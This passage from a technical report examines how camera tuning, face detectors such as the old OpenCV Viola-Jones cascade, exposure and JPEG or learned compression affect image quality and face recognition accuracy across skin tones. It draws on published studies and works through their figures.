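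Regional tuning shows that these settings are choices, because the same hardware is tuned differently for different markets. It may also serve local buyers better than one worldwide setting would. But Tecno tunes for local aesthetic preferences as well as for accuracy, and the two can conflict. If most buyers in a market prefer their skin to look lighter than it is, a camera tuned to please them will be less accurate, and anyone who wants an accurate photo will have to correct it. Region is also a crude guide to a person's skin tone, since skin tones vary widely within any large city.

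### Tone curve and noise reduction

A phone's sensor typically records 1,024 levels of brightness, and the finished picture has 256 in each colour. The *tone curve* determines how the first set is converted to the second. Most makers also use it to increase contrast, which people tend to like, usually by making shadows darker and highlights brighter. A maker who applies a mild curve of this kind treats the darker face as shadow, perhaps lowering it from 85 to 76 while raising the lighter one from 160 to 168. The picture as a whole may still look better.

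Noise reduction comes before or after this step, depending on the processor. Light arrives as photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies randomly. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count typically varies by √*N*, so the noise is 1/√*N* of the signal. Suppose each pixel collects 3,500 photons on the lighter face and 900 on the darker one. The noise is then about 1.7 percent of the signal on the lighter face and 3.3 percent on the darker one.

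Software that smooths away anything fainter than the expected noise would keep skin texture with 2.5 percent contrast on the lighter face but erase it on the darker one. Real filters are more sophisticated and use the surrounding pixels to separate texture from noise. But camera makers can set the filter strength as they prefer, and a setting judged only on well-lit faces of 35 percent reflectance will probably be too strong for some other faces.

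People usually judge the results of all these steps by eye, although a growing share of pictures now go to AI models. In *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained an image processor together with the model that would receive its pictures. This improved object detection over conventional processing, both in daylight and at night. The experiment used objects and street scenes and didn't compare skin tones, but it confirms that a picture tuned for human viewers isn't necessarily the best one for a model. Face recognition errors are a separate matter, since they also depend on the recogniser.

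### Skin scales and a test with ten faces

To test whether a camera works equally well for everyone, testers have to decide which skin tones to include. For a long time, many used the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in 1975 to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. It now has six types, from skin that always burns to skin that hardly ever does. How easily skin burns is an imperfect guide to its colour, and most of the types describe fairly light skin, so the scale distinguishes few darker tones.

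The Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone skin scale to represent more of the world's population, and Google adopted it. A scale with more tones can still cover the range unevenly, so *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales* measures the lightness of each swatch on several scales. These scales help testers check that no part of the range is missing, but they don't specify how bright a camera should make a face.

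The most informative laboratory test here is *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones* (2024), by Borek, Schwartz and Spooner of Imatest, a company that sells camera-testing software. They generated ten faces with AI, matched them to the ten Monk skin tones, printed them life-size and filmed each beside a colour chart with three webcams and three common phones. They also filmed a dark-skinned and a light-skinned mannequin with the webcams.

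One webcam, which had no face detection, reproduced the colour chart about equally well with either mannequin but severely underexposed the darker one. Another brightened the whole picture when it detected the darker face, which improved the face but made the chart far too bright. The second webcam's average colour error on the chart was 20 with the darker mannequin and 3.5 with the lighter one, on a measure where a difference of about 1 is barely visible.

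With the ten printed faces, errors in face brightness and chart colours both tended to grow as skin got darker. The devices also differed more from one another on dark faces than on light ones.

The brightness error may have grown partly because Borek and colleagues calculated it as a percentage of the correct lightness. On the usual lightness scale from 0 to 100, the two faces in the earlier example would be at about 66 and 36. An error of 6 units would be 9 percent for the lighter face and 17 percent for the darker one. The chart's colour error doesn't have this problem, and it rose too. Borek and colleagues acknowledge that printed skin reflects light differently from real skin. Six devices are also too few to represent the market.

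### Google's Real Tone

The best-known attempt to retune a camera for darker skin is Google's Real Tone, which has been built into Pixel phones since the Pixel 6 in 2021. *Technical Responses To Critique* (Bhattacharjee and Ribes, 2025) reports that criticism of the old film standards reached Google's staff partly through scholarship such as Roth's, and through newspapers, magazines and university photography classes. Supporters of the idea inside the company then had to turn it into engineering tasks that fit a product schedule and budget.

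Google's *Image equity* says that the company's engineers trained the face detector on a much more diverse set of images, because the camera has to find a face before it can set the exposure for it. It says they also revised the automatic white balance and exposure, with advice from photographers and other image experts, so that skin would not look unnaturally dark or bright.

Another change corrects for stray light, which enters the lens from outside the scene and spreads a faint haze over the picture. Google's teams noticed that the haze washed out darker skin more. For example, if it adds 3 percentage points everywhere, the lighter face rises from 35 to 38 percent and the darker one from 9 to 12. Two patches of skin that differed by 10 percent now differ by 9.2 percent on the lighter face and only 7.5 percent on the darker one. Software can estimate the haze and subtract it.

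Google also says that the experts' thousands of portraits made its image collections "25 times more diverse". Without a definition of diversity, that figure could refer to the number of portraits, the spread of skin tones or something else, so it doesn't show how much the pictures improved.

There is little independent evidence on Real Tone. In November 2021, ABC7 News' *Image equity* compared a Pixel 6 with a Samsung Galaxy S21 and an iPhone 13 Pro on people with different skin tones, including a group in front of a window. In one set, the Samsung's pictures were slightly softer and bluer, the iPhone's were slightly darker, and the two people pictured preferred the Pixel's. This result is encouraging, but the test was informal, and the phones differed in lenses and sensors as well as software. Borek and colleagues don't name the phones they tested, so their results can't be linked to Real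 Tone. A better test would process the same raw sensor readings with the settings from before and after Real Tone, then ask people with a range of skin tones which result looks like them.

### Dark surfaces reflect less light

A camera isn't biased just because dark things come out dark, and this weakens some of the evidence of camera bias. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (McDuff, 2021) compares the average brightness of faces in photographs from several countries. On a scale from 0 to 255, faces from Britain, Germany and Australia cluster around the middle, while those from Mali, Nigeria and Jamaica are much closer to zero. McDuff attributes this to makers optimising cameras for lighter skin. But a perfectly accurate camera would also put a face that reflects 9 percent of light at 85 and one that reflects 35 percent at 160, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference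 is due to the camera.

In the window example, the darker face falls from 160 to 85 because of its reflectance, and an accurate picture should show that difference. It falls further, from 85 to 60, because the metering prioritized the window. A different setting would have prevented the second drop, but the window might have turned plain white.

Noise also has a physical cause, because the darker face sends fewer photons to the sensor in the same exposure. Software can't recover the missing photons, but phones can collect more by taking several pictures in quick succession and merging them, as Delbracio and colleagues describe. If nothing moves, four exposures give the darker face 3,600 photons per pixel, slightly more than the lighter face had in one. Google's HDR+ method merges between two and eight frames, which it deliberately underexposes to protect the highlights. The maker decides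 how many frames to take and how far to brighten the shadows afterwards. Taking more frames adds some delay and blur.

Group portraits are still the hardest case. One more stop of exposure brings the darker face up to 118 and the lighter one to 218. Any shiny patch on the lighter face that reflects more than half the light would then be pure white. Two more stops would leave the lighter face with no detail. Modern phones can brighten one part of a picture more than another, which helps a lot, but the software then has to locate both faces and decide how bright each should be.

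Borek and colleagues tested the devices on the same printed faces in the same light, so reflectance can't explain why the results differed so much for the darker faces. Differences in lenses and sensors may explain some of the variation. But several devices visibly brightened the whole scene as the face got darker, and two did not, which is the sort of difference a manufacturer can change in software.

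## How image capture affects face recognition

A face recognition system can fail before it compares any faces. In an American test of two travel kiosks, one failed to get a usable picture of 44 out of 624 volunteers, and the failures were more common among people with darker skin. Researchers traced much of the fault to an old, free face-detection program. Bad exposure also causes errors with pictures that a system accepts, and these errors sometimes affect light-skinned people more.

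### From camera to match

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report by the US standards institute NIST, describe the usual chain. A *face detector* finds the face in the picture. A neural network turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers, and a *matcher* compares the list with a stored one. ArcFace, an open matcher that many researchers use, shrinks the face to 112 by 112 pixels and produces 512 numbers. It scores two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity,

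$$s(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two pictures as the same person.

Face recognition can fail in three ways. In a *failure to acquire*, the system gets no usable picture because it took none, found no face or rejected the picture for poor quality. In a *false non-match*, the similarity score for two pictures of the same person falls below the system's threshold. In a *false match*, the score for pictures of two different people is above it. Most systems use one threshold for everybody, and raising it reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

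If *F* is the rate of failure to acquire and *N* the rate of false non-match, the share of legitimate users a system turns away is

$$R = F + (1-F)N.$$

With *F* at 8 percent and *N* at 1 percent, that comes to 8.9 percent. A test that starts from finished photographs would measure only the 1 percent.

Grother and colleagues point out that a second attempt usually fixes a false non-match. Trying again may not fix a failure to acquire that comes from how a particular camera and detector process a particular face, since all three will be the same a minute later.

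### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two kiosks that were already in limited use and nearly ready for wide deployment. Each kiosk had to take one picture of each person, with little or no help from staff. Every volunteer used kiosk A and then kiosk B. Kiosk A failed to photograph two people, while kiosk B failed to photograph 44, all but one of whom kiosk A had photographed.

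The team used a colorimeter to measure the lightness of each volunteer's skin at both temples, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Kiosk B failed for 17.7 percent of the darkest-skinned group and for no one in one of the lighter-skinned groups. It also failed for 24 percent of people wearing head coverings, compared with 5 percent of people without them, and for 15 percent of people wearing glasses, compared with 3 percent of people without them.

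These factors overlap, since older people wear glasses more often, for example. To separate them, the team fitted a model of the probability *p* of failure:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.23 - 0.63L + 0.52A + 1.90H + 1.92G.$$

*L* and *A* are skin lightness and age, in standard deviations from the average. *H* and *G* are 1 for someone wearing a head covering or glasses, respectively, and 0 otherwise. For a person of average age wearing neither, the model's predicted failure rate at kiosk B is 0.45 percent for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03 percent for the darkest.

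If both people wear glasses, the equation gives about 3 percent and 38 percent. Few volunteers were that extreme, so the second figure is rough, but it shows how a small disadvantage can grow when conditions get harder. Of the two factors, glasses and skin, a traveller can change only the glasses.

### Tracing the fault to the detector

Kiosk B found faces with an old detector from OpenCV, a free library of image software. The maker of kiosk A didn't disclose its method. Cook and colleagues tested whether the detector caused kiosk B's problems by running it on kiosk A's pictures, because the people kiosk B had trouble with were underrepresented in its own. They also tested a detector from Dlib, another free library, and a newer one based on a neural network. The table shows the share of faces each detector missed.

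| Detector | Kiosk A's pictures | Enrolment photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, old | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The old detector missed about as many faces in kiosk A's pictures as kiosk B had failed to acquire (7.05 percent). Skin lightness again had the largest effect, with an estimated failure rate of 0.28 percent for the lightest skin and 24.34 percent for the darkest. The paper's abstract gives these two figures, which a reader could easily mistake for kiosk B's own failure rates, which ranged from 0.45 to 8.03 percent. The estimate for the darkest skin has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could well be 15 or 35 percent.

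Glasses and head coverings also mattered in both cases. Age didn't affect the detector, so something else about kiosk B probably caused its trouble with older people. The team didn't report testing kiosk B with a new detector, which would have shown how many of the 44 failures the old one caused. Still, the old detector failed at a similar rate on another machine's pictures, with three of the same four risk factors, which is strong evidence that it caused many of kiosk B's failures.

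The neural network found all 622 faces, so its true miss rate on such pictures is probably below 0.5 percent. This also rules out kiosk A's camera as the problem, because its pictures must have contained enough information to find every face.

Dlib's detector, by contrast, was affected more by height than by skin tone. Its estimated miss rate rose from 0.32 to 5.91 percent with darker skin, but from 0.02 percent for the shortest volunteers to 22.8 percent for the tallest, probably because the camera was below their faces. A developer who switched to Dlib from the other free detector would have halved the failures, but many of the remaining ones would have involved tall people.

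The enrolment photographs show how a fault like this can go unnoticed in testing. Volunteers faced the camera in front of a grey background, without hats or glasses, and the old detector missed only two of 624. A company that tested it on passport-style pictures would have found almost nothing wrong. A company that tested it in a real hall, but mostly on light-skinned employees, could also have missed the problem.

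### How the old detector works

The detector's design comes from Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, who wanted to find faces in video on an ordinary computer of the time. It works on a greyscale picture:

1. Move a square window across the picture, and repeat with windows 1.25 times larger each time.
2. In each window, add up the brightness in one rectangle and subtract the total for the rectangle next to it. The eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks below them.
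3. Compare the difference with a threshold, and combine several such comparisons in a weighted vote.
4. If the vote goes against a face, discard the window. Otherwise pass it to the next, slightly stricter stage.

A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 of these rectangle comparisons. Training selects a small number that distinguish faces well from other things and sets their thresholds.

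The original detector has 38 stages. Most windows contain no face, and the detector rejects them early, which makes it fast. But it also rejects any face that fails a single stage. Suppose each stage keeps 99.9 percent of one group's faces and 99.5 percent of another's, and the stages make their mistakes independently. After 38 stages, the detector has kept 96 percent of the first group's faces and only 83 percent of the second's.

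The reason detectors fail more often on dark faces is less certain. In the earlier camera example, a shadow beside the nose changed the brightness by seven steps on the lighter face and four on the darker one. Detectors of this kind normally rescale the contrast in each window, which should remove much of the darker face's disadvantage. But rescaling also amplifies noise, and a bright wall behind a dark face can use up much of the available contrast.

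The training faces are another possible cause. Lienhart, Kuranov and Pisarevsky (2003) released a trained face detector with OpenCV, and developers have been able to download one ever since. The file contains rectangles and thresholds but not the training faces, so developers can't check how many of those people had dark skin. The training set plausibly had too few dark-skinned faces, but calling that the cause would be a guess.

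Developers inherit the detector much as Naver inherited Whisper's slices. Cook and colleagues report that programmers download OpenCV's Python package over half a million times a day. Tutorials teach its old detector, and customers who buy a face recognition system generally don't ask how well it finds faces. The team wants library maintainers to deprecate such methods (mark them as outdated) when a better one is about as easy to use.

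There are reasons to keep the old detector available: existing programs depend on it, teachers use it, and neural networks need more computing power and large collections of faces, which raise privacy problems. But these are weak arguments against a warning, especially when the better detector runs in the same library.

### Why lightness predicted failure better than race

Kiosk B failed with 9.4 percent of Black volunteers and 4.0 percent of white ones. But when the team chose which factors to keep in its model, race dropped out and skin lightness stayed. The choice rested on the Bayesian information criterion,

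$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat{L},$$

where *k* is the number of fitted quantities, *n* the number of people and *L̂* the model's best likelihood. Lower is better. With 624 people, each added quantity costs 6.4 points and has to improve the fit by more than that. Once the model included lightness, race didn't.

This makes sense because a camera records reflected light, not how people describe their race. Racial categories are also a poor guide to skin lightness. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that in measurements at the same laboratory, people who identified as white mostly had a lightness of 50 or more, while those who identified as Black ranged widely, with many above 50. A test with many Black volunteers could therefore include few people with very dark skin.

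Forty-four failures are too few to rule out a small separate effect of race. Even if lightness explains the whole difference between racial groups, the burden still falls mainly on Black travellers.

### One matcher and eleven cameras

The same group had already found that the effect of skin lightness depends on the equipment. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) had 363 people use eleven commercial capture systems and ran all the pictures through the same matching algorithm. Darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower similarity scores between pictures of the same person, and skin lightness had the strongest effect of any factor they tested. But its effect on scores varied between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one.

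Because the matcher never changed, the differences between systems must come from how they captured the pictures. A ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the maximum for any factor to matter, is unlikely to fully explain these differences, because the effects of the other factors, such as age and eyewear, didn't vary between systems in the same way.

The scores also leave out people whom a system failed to photograph. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) used 3,324 pictures of 333 people from the same 2018 event and notes that every device failed to photograph at least one person. If each person used each device once, about 9 percent of attempts produced no picture. If the people missing from the pictures had darker skin on average, the scores understate the problem.

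Later tests varied the matcher as well. In a presentation, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) compared 148 combinations of camera and matcher. The best model of the scores included facial lightness for 61 percent of the combinations and race for only 6 percent. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that the top systems identified over 98 percent of people in every group, while the worst had a 10-point difference by skin tone. A buyer could evidently have avoided most of the problem by choosing a different product.

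### Pictures that are too dark or too bright

Exposure can affect false matches too. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) studied 127,319 police photographs from the MORPH collection. They measured the average skin brightness of the upper face on a scale from 0 to 255 and compared pairs of pictures of different people. The table shows false matches per million comparisons. "Middle" pairs come from the middle 70 percent of brightness, and "extreme" pairs come from the brightest 5 percent for white people and the darkest 5 percent for Black people.

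| | ArcFace, middle | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial matcher, middle | Commercial matcher, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 96 | 255 | 96 | 166 |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 | 528 | 921 |
| Black men | 374 | 462 | 34 | 51 |
| Black women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 263 | 285 |

With ArcFace, overexposure more than doubled false matches for white people. Underexposure raised them by 24 percent for Black men and 59 percent for Black women. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of detail, which makes different people's faces harder to tell apart. Skin pixels differed from the face's average brightness by about 35 levels in well-exposed faces and about 25 in the most overexposed and underexposed ones.

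If one picture is dark and the other bright, they look less alike, whether or not they show the same person. This makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common.

Exposure explains only a small part of the differences between groups. Even in the middle range of exposure, ArcFace produced 34 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 in good photographs. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, while most others had high ones, which suggests that the training pictures contribute to the differences.

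Dark skin in itself does not seem to cause false matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments on photographs of Black men. Skin ratings were nearly the same in the pairs most likely to produce a false match as in pairs with average scores. If dark skin were the cause, the men in the first set should have had darker skin.

### When white women score lower

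False non-matches depend more on the photograph. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin raises the false non-match rate. Which exposure error is more common depends on the setup. In Grother and colleagues' tests on police photographs taken with standard lighting, Black and white Americans had the lowest false non-match rates. In their tests on border photographs taken in a hurry, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

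Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, found a case where white women did worse. They took pairs of MORPH photographs showing the same woman and scored them with a version of ArcFace. White women averaged about 0.72 and Black women about 0.76. To measure the gap, the team used

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}},$$

the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. It started at about 0.52.

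Many of the white women's pictures were overexposed. The team sorted photographs by the number of peaks in the distribution of skin brightness, and a single peak usually meant poor lighting. In 40 percent of the white women's single-peak pictures, at least a quarter of the skin was almost pure white.

The team then selected 3,000 pairs from each group, leaving out single-peak pictures and requiring at least one picture in each pair to have three or more peaks. This cut *d*′ by 57.6 percent, to about 0.22. The gap narrowed while average scores rose for both groups, by 4.7 percent for white women and 1.3 percent for Black women. Matching the groups on how much brightness differed within each pair cut *d*′ by up to 46.8 percent.

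These percentages describe the distance between scores, not error rates. If nearly all the scores were already above the threshold, closing the gap would prevent few errors. The team also selected from existing photographs rather than relighting anyone. Two pictures with similar lighting may come from the same week, when the woman had the same haircut, which would also raise their score. Photographing the same women at several exposures would avoid this problem.

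Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each sitter so that the skin's brightness is between about 160 and 205. In MORPH, around 60 percent of white people's pictures were already in that range, but only 24 percent of Black men's and 28 percent of Black women's. But passport rules require photographs to show skin tones naturally. In the earlier camera example, the darker face had a brightness of 85 in an accurate picture, so a photograph at 160 would make that person look much lighter than they are. A passport office could light each sitter for the matcher and darken the printed copy to the person's real skin tone, but it would have to keep two versions of every photograph.

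## What image compression discards

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by dropping detail that people rarely notice. Light compression makes no noticeable difference to face recognition. Extreme compression lowers accuracy for everyone, and most of all for people with dark skin. There is much less evidence about the settings in between, which most software uses. Newer codecs that learn from photographs can also make dark skin look lighter when they compress a picture to very few bits.

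### How JPEG stores a picture

JPEG software normally starts by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, *Y*, and two colour values:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

$$C_b = 128 + 0.564\,(B-Y), \qquad C_r = 128 + 0.713\,(R-Y).$$

Green has the largest weight because it contributes most to the brightness people see. For the two faces in the white balance example, the formulas give these values:

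| | Red, green, blue | *Y* | *C_b* | *C_r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter face | 181, 155, 137 | 161 | 115 | 142 |
| Darker face | 105, 80, 63 | 86 | 115 | 142 |

The colour values are the same, so in this example the whole difference between the two skins is in the brightness channel.

The software then usually applies *chroma subsampling*, storing one pair of colour values for every square of four pixels. Those pixels take six numbers instead of twelve. Viewers seldom notice, because the eye sees fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. Neighbouring pixels on smooth skin have nearly the same colour, so this step loses little there and most at edges such as the outline of the lips.

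Next, the software divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to something like a fine checkerboard. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is a value in the block minus 128, the strength of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down is

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac14\, C(u)\,C(v) \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

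where *C* is 1/√2 for zero and 1 otherwise. This *discrete cosine transform* is reversible, so it loses almost nothing by itself.

Most of the loss comes from the *quantization table*, which holds a step size for each of the 64 patterns. The software divides each pattern's strength by its step and rounds to a whole number, and the program that opens the picture multiplies by the step again. With a step of 16, a detail of strength 12 becomes 0.75, which rounds to 1 and comes back as 16. A detail of strength 6 becomes 0.375, which rounds to 0, so the detail is lost. In a smooth part of a picture, perhaps half a dozen of the 64 numbers are nonzero after rounding. A final lossless stage can then pack a block that took 512 bits into about 30.

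The JPEG standard leaves the table to the user but prints two examples. The steps for brightness run from 10 to 121, generally larger for finer patterns. In the table for colour, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993) warns that these tables are "not necessarily suitable for any particular application". Programmers adopted them all the same. They are written into Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from libjpeg, a free library that many programs use. The library multiplies every step by a percentage *S*, which depends on the quality setting *q*:

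$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/q & \text{if } q < 50,\\ 200 - 2q & \text{if } q \ge 50. \end{cases}$$

A step of 16 becomes 2 at quality 95, 8 at quality 75 (the library's default) and 160 at quality 5.

### The same shadow on two faces

JPEG uses the same rounding steps for every face, but the details it rounds away are stronger on some faces than on others. In the camera example, a 10 percent dip in reflected light changed the stored brightness by seven levels on the lighter face and four on the darker one. If dips like this form a ripple of three half-waves across a block, the formula gives the ripple a strength of about 20 on the lighter face and 12 on the darker one. The step for that pattern in the example table is 16.

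| Quality | Step | Lighter face | Darker face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | kept | kept |
| 75 | 8 | kept | kept |
| 50 | 16 | kept | kept |
| 25 | 32 | kept | lost |
| 5 | 160 | lost | lost |

Between about quality 20 and quality 30, the ripple survives only on the lighter face. The same happens to bolder details at lower settings and to fainter, less important details at higher ones.

JPEG's designers considered a rule that would have widened this difference, as five of them describe in a history of the format, *JPEG-1 standard 25 years* (Hudson, Léger and colleagues, 2018). Viewers notice less in dark areas, so the team tried larger steps for dark blocks. They dropped the idea because neighbouring blocks with different steps looked different at high compression, and the files hardly got smaller. Dark skin would probably have lost more detail under that rule, but the team dropped it for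 reasons that applied to pictures in general.

### The viewers and the test pictures

The step sizes came from eyesight experiments. According to Hudson and colleagues, laboratories at the German company ANT, the French research centre CCETT and the Copenhagen telephone company measured the faintest strength at which each of the 64 patterns became visible under standard viewing conditions, and used that strength as the step size. The viewers were looking for wave patterns, so nobody's face directly influenced the step sizes. The reference population is people with good enough eyesight at a fixed distance from a 1980s screen.

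Ahumada, Watson and Peterson, of NASA and IBM, pointed out in 1993 that the example tables suited one viewing situation and came with no advice for others. They built a formula that predicts the visible threshold from the screen's brightness, its pixel size and the viewer's distance. For one typical screen, the formula gave a step of 21 for the average level of the red channel, *C_r*, and 45 for the blue channel, *C_b*, because viewers notice errors in blue less. The standard's example uses one table for both channels.

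Enlarging a photograph can reveal compression losses that were invisible at the intended viewing distance. An AI model has no viewing distance and, as with MP3 audio, might use detail that people can't perceive.

The JPEG committee used test pictures to choose between rival compression methods. Britain's Independent Broadcasting Authority supplied the first set, at television resolution. Ten methods entered in 1987, and three reached the final in January 1988. For the final, the committee used five new photographs that nobody had used to tune a method, and viewers compared each compressed picture with the original. Using new photographs was good practice, but five can't include many kinds of face or lighting.

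The best-known test picture for image compression is Lena, a crop from a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén. Researchers compared compression methods on it for decades, starting in 1973. Many journals now discourage or ban it, and Forsén has asked that it be retired. Researchers also commonly use a set of 24 photographs released by Kodak, only a few of which show a face close up. A codec could do badly on dark faces in poor light and still score well on both Lena and the Kodak set. This matters less for JPEG, whose quantization steps came from wave patterns, than for codecs that learn everything from photographs.

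### Face recognition after heavy compression

Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) ran the main experiment on JPEG and skin tone, in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*. They trained ArcFace on photographs of 28,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups. They then tested how well the model could tell whether two photographs from another collection, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 percent. The team compressed the test photographs at four quality settings and sorted the results by Fitzpatrick skin type, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The last column is for a model trained on photographs compressed at quality 5 as well. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

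| Skin type | Original | Quality 95 | Quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, compressed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.86 | 92.86 | 86.88 | 84.72 | 72.43 | 79.57 |
| 2 | 96.33 | 96.27 | 89.98 | 85.98 | 68.45 | 85.93 |
| 3 | 93.98 | 94.05 | 86.07 | 81.03 | 67.05 | 79.93 |
| 4 | 94.07 | 94.05 | 87.72 | 83.47 | 67.28 | 79.23 |
| 5 | 94.85 | 94.87 | 85.98 | 80.17 | 60.32 | 76.97 |
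| 6 | 94.82 | 94.85 | 86.55 | 79.35 | 61.75 | 77.72 |

At quality 5, accuracy fell by 33.1 points for the darkest skin type (Type 6) and 20.4 points for the lightest (Type 1). The model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing for Type 6 and about half for Type 1.

Quality 5 is far below what anyone would choose for a photograph of a person. The extra loss for the darkest type shrinks quickly as quality improves, to 7.3 points at quality 10 and 2.3 at quality 15. Quality 95 had no noticeable effect on any group. (Most photographs in such collections are already JPEGs, so this really shows that a second, light compression does no harm.)

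Yucer and colleagues give no results by skin type for any quality setting from 20 to 90. They picked 5, 10 and 15 because a standard measure of picture quality fell fastest there. They used 75 to compare ways of training the model, but reported only the average and the spread across all the facial features they studied. The trend suggests that the gap is small at ordinary settings. The test is still worth repeating at 30, 50 and 75 because, based on the ripple example, some details should disappear only from darker faces in part of that range.

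The table also can't show that skin tone itself is the cause. Accuracy for people with curly hair fell from 93.15 to 59.53 percent, as steep a drop as for dark skin, and the two groups overlap heavily. Accuracy also fell sharply for people with full lips and for people with *monolid* eyes (without a crease in the upper lid). JPEG discards fine detail such as curls and eyelids first, so part of the loss may have little to do with how much light the skin reflects.

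### What training on compressed pictures restores

Training on compressed photographs raised the darkest type's accuracy at quality 5 from 61.75 to 77.72 percent, recovering about half of the loss. The compressed pictures must still have contained details that a model trained on clean photographs couldn't use. Some of the remaining loss probably can't be recovered.

It is harder to say whether this training also makes the system fairer, because the result depends on which type the darkest is compared with. Accuracy for the lightest type, Type 1, rose from 72.43 to 79.57 percent. The darkest type's extra loss relative to Type 1, measured from the original photographs, therefore shrank from 12.6 points to 3.8. Relative to Type 2, the extra loss grew from 5.2 points to 6.7.

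Type 2 is probably the better comparison, because the Type 1 scores seem to rest on few pairs. Yucer and colleagues describe 6,000 pairs for each feature, but a score of 92.86 percent isn't possible with 6,000 pairs, since 5,571 correct answers would give 92.85 percent and 5,572 would give 92.87. All the published Type 1 scores fit a total of 602 pairs. With that few, each score could easily be off by one or two points, and the remaining gap of 3.8 points is barely distinguishable from none. The spread of accuracy over all 21 categories of skin, hair, eyes, nose and lips hardly changed at quality 5 either, with a standard deviation of 3.85 points before compression and 3.81 after. It fell by about a quarter at quality 10 and a fifth at quality 15.

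So a developer who expects badly compressed pictures should train on some, because every group gains a great deal. The gain may be smaller in practice, because each model in the experiment was tested only at the quality setting it was trained on, while a real system gets pictures from many phones and apps at many settings.

Storing colour at full resolution may help too. When Yucer and colleagues repeated the quality 5 test without chroma subsampling, the spread of false match rates across categories fell by 16 percent in one set-up and 11 percent in another. The abstract presents the 16 percent as an improvement in the false match rate itself, but it was the spread that fell by that much. They conclude that subsampling harms darker skin more. The two faces in the first table have identical colour values, so skin tone alone wouldn't produce that effect, though the colours around the eyes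 and lips might. The full-colour files also stored four times as many colour values at the same setting. Comparing the two versions at equal file size would show whether the colour itself helped or just the extra data.

### Codecs that learn from faces

A learned image codec has an encoder and a decoder, like the neural audio codecs described earlier. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$D + \lambda R,$$

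where *D* is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, *R* is the number of bits stored, and λ sets how heavily each bit counts. No human eyesight tests enter into this unless someone builds them into *D*. The codec spends its bits on whatever reduces *D* most for the training pictures.

*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine learned codecs on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The lowest rates were around 0.02 bits per pixel, or about 82 bits for a whole face, which is less than the 96 bits UTF-8 uses to store the word पानी.

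At such rates, African faces visibly came out lighter, while other groups' skin changed less. The usual error measures gave almost no sign of this. One of them is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the pixel values. It was nearly equal for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces at every rate. A second measure, which compares local structure, was nearly equal too. A third, which uses a neural network to approximate human judgement, was only slightly worse for African faces.

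Equal errors in pixel values can still change appearance by different amounts. Suppose a codec moves both faces from the camera example ten levels towards the middle of the scale, the darker one from 85 to 95 and the lighter one from 160 to 150. PSNR is 28 for both. The darker face's apparent reflectance rises from 9 to 11 percent, an increase of about a quarter, while the lighter face's falls by only 13 percent of its earlier value. PSNR also averages over the whole picture, so smaller errors in hair or background can offset a change in skin.

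To measure the change, the team trained a program to classify the skin type in each picture. As the bit rate fell, its accuracy dropped sharply for African faces and stayed fairly steady for the others. The researchers also had 100 people classify 60 African faces from RFW and another 100 classify versions of those faces rebuilt at about 0.02 bits per pixel. Accuracy was 32 percent lower for the rebuilt faces, which raters tended to see as lighter. This is good evidence that the codec changed skin tone, but it doesn't confirm the difference between groups, because nobody rated Asian, Caucasian or Indian faces.

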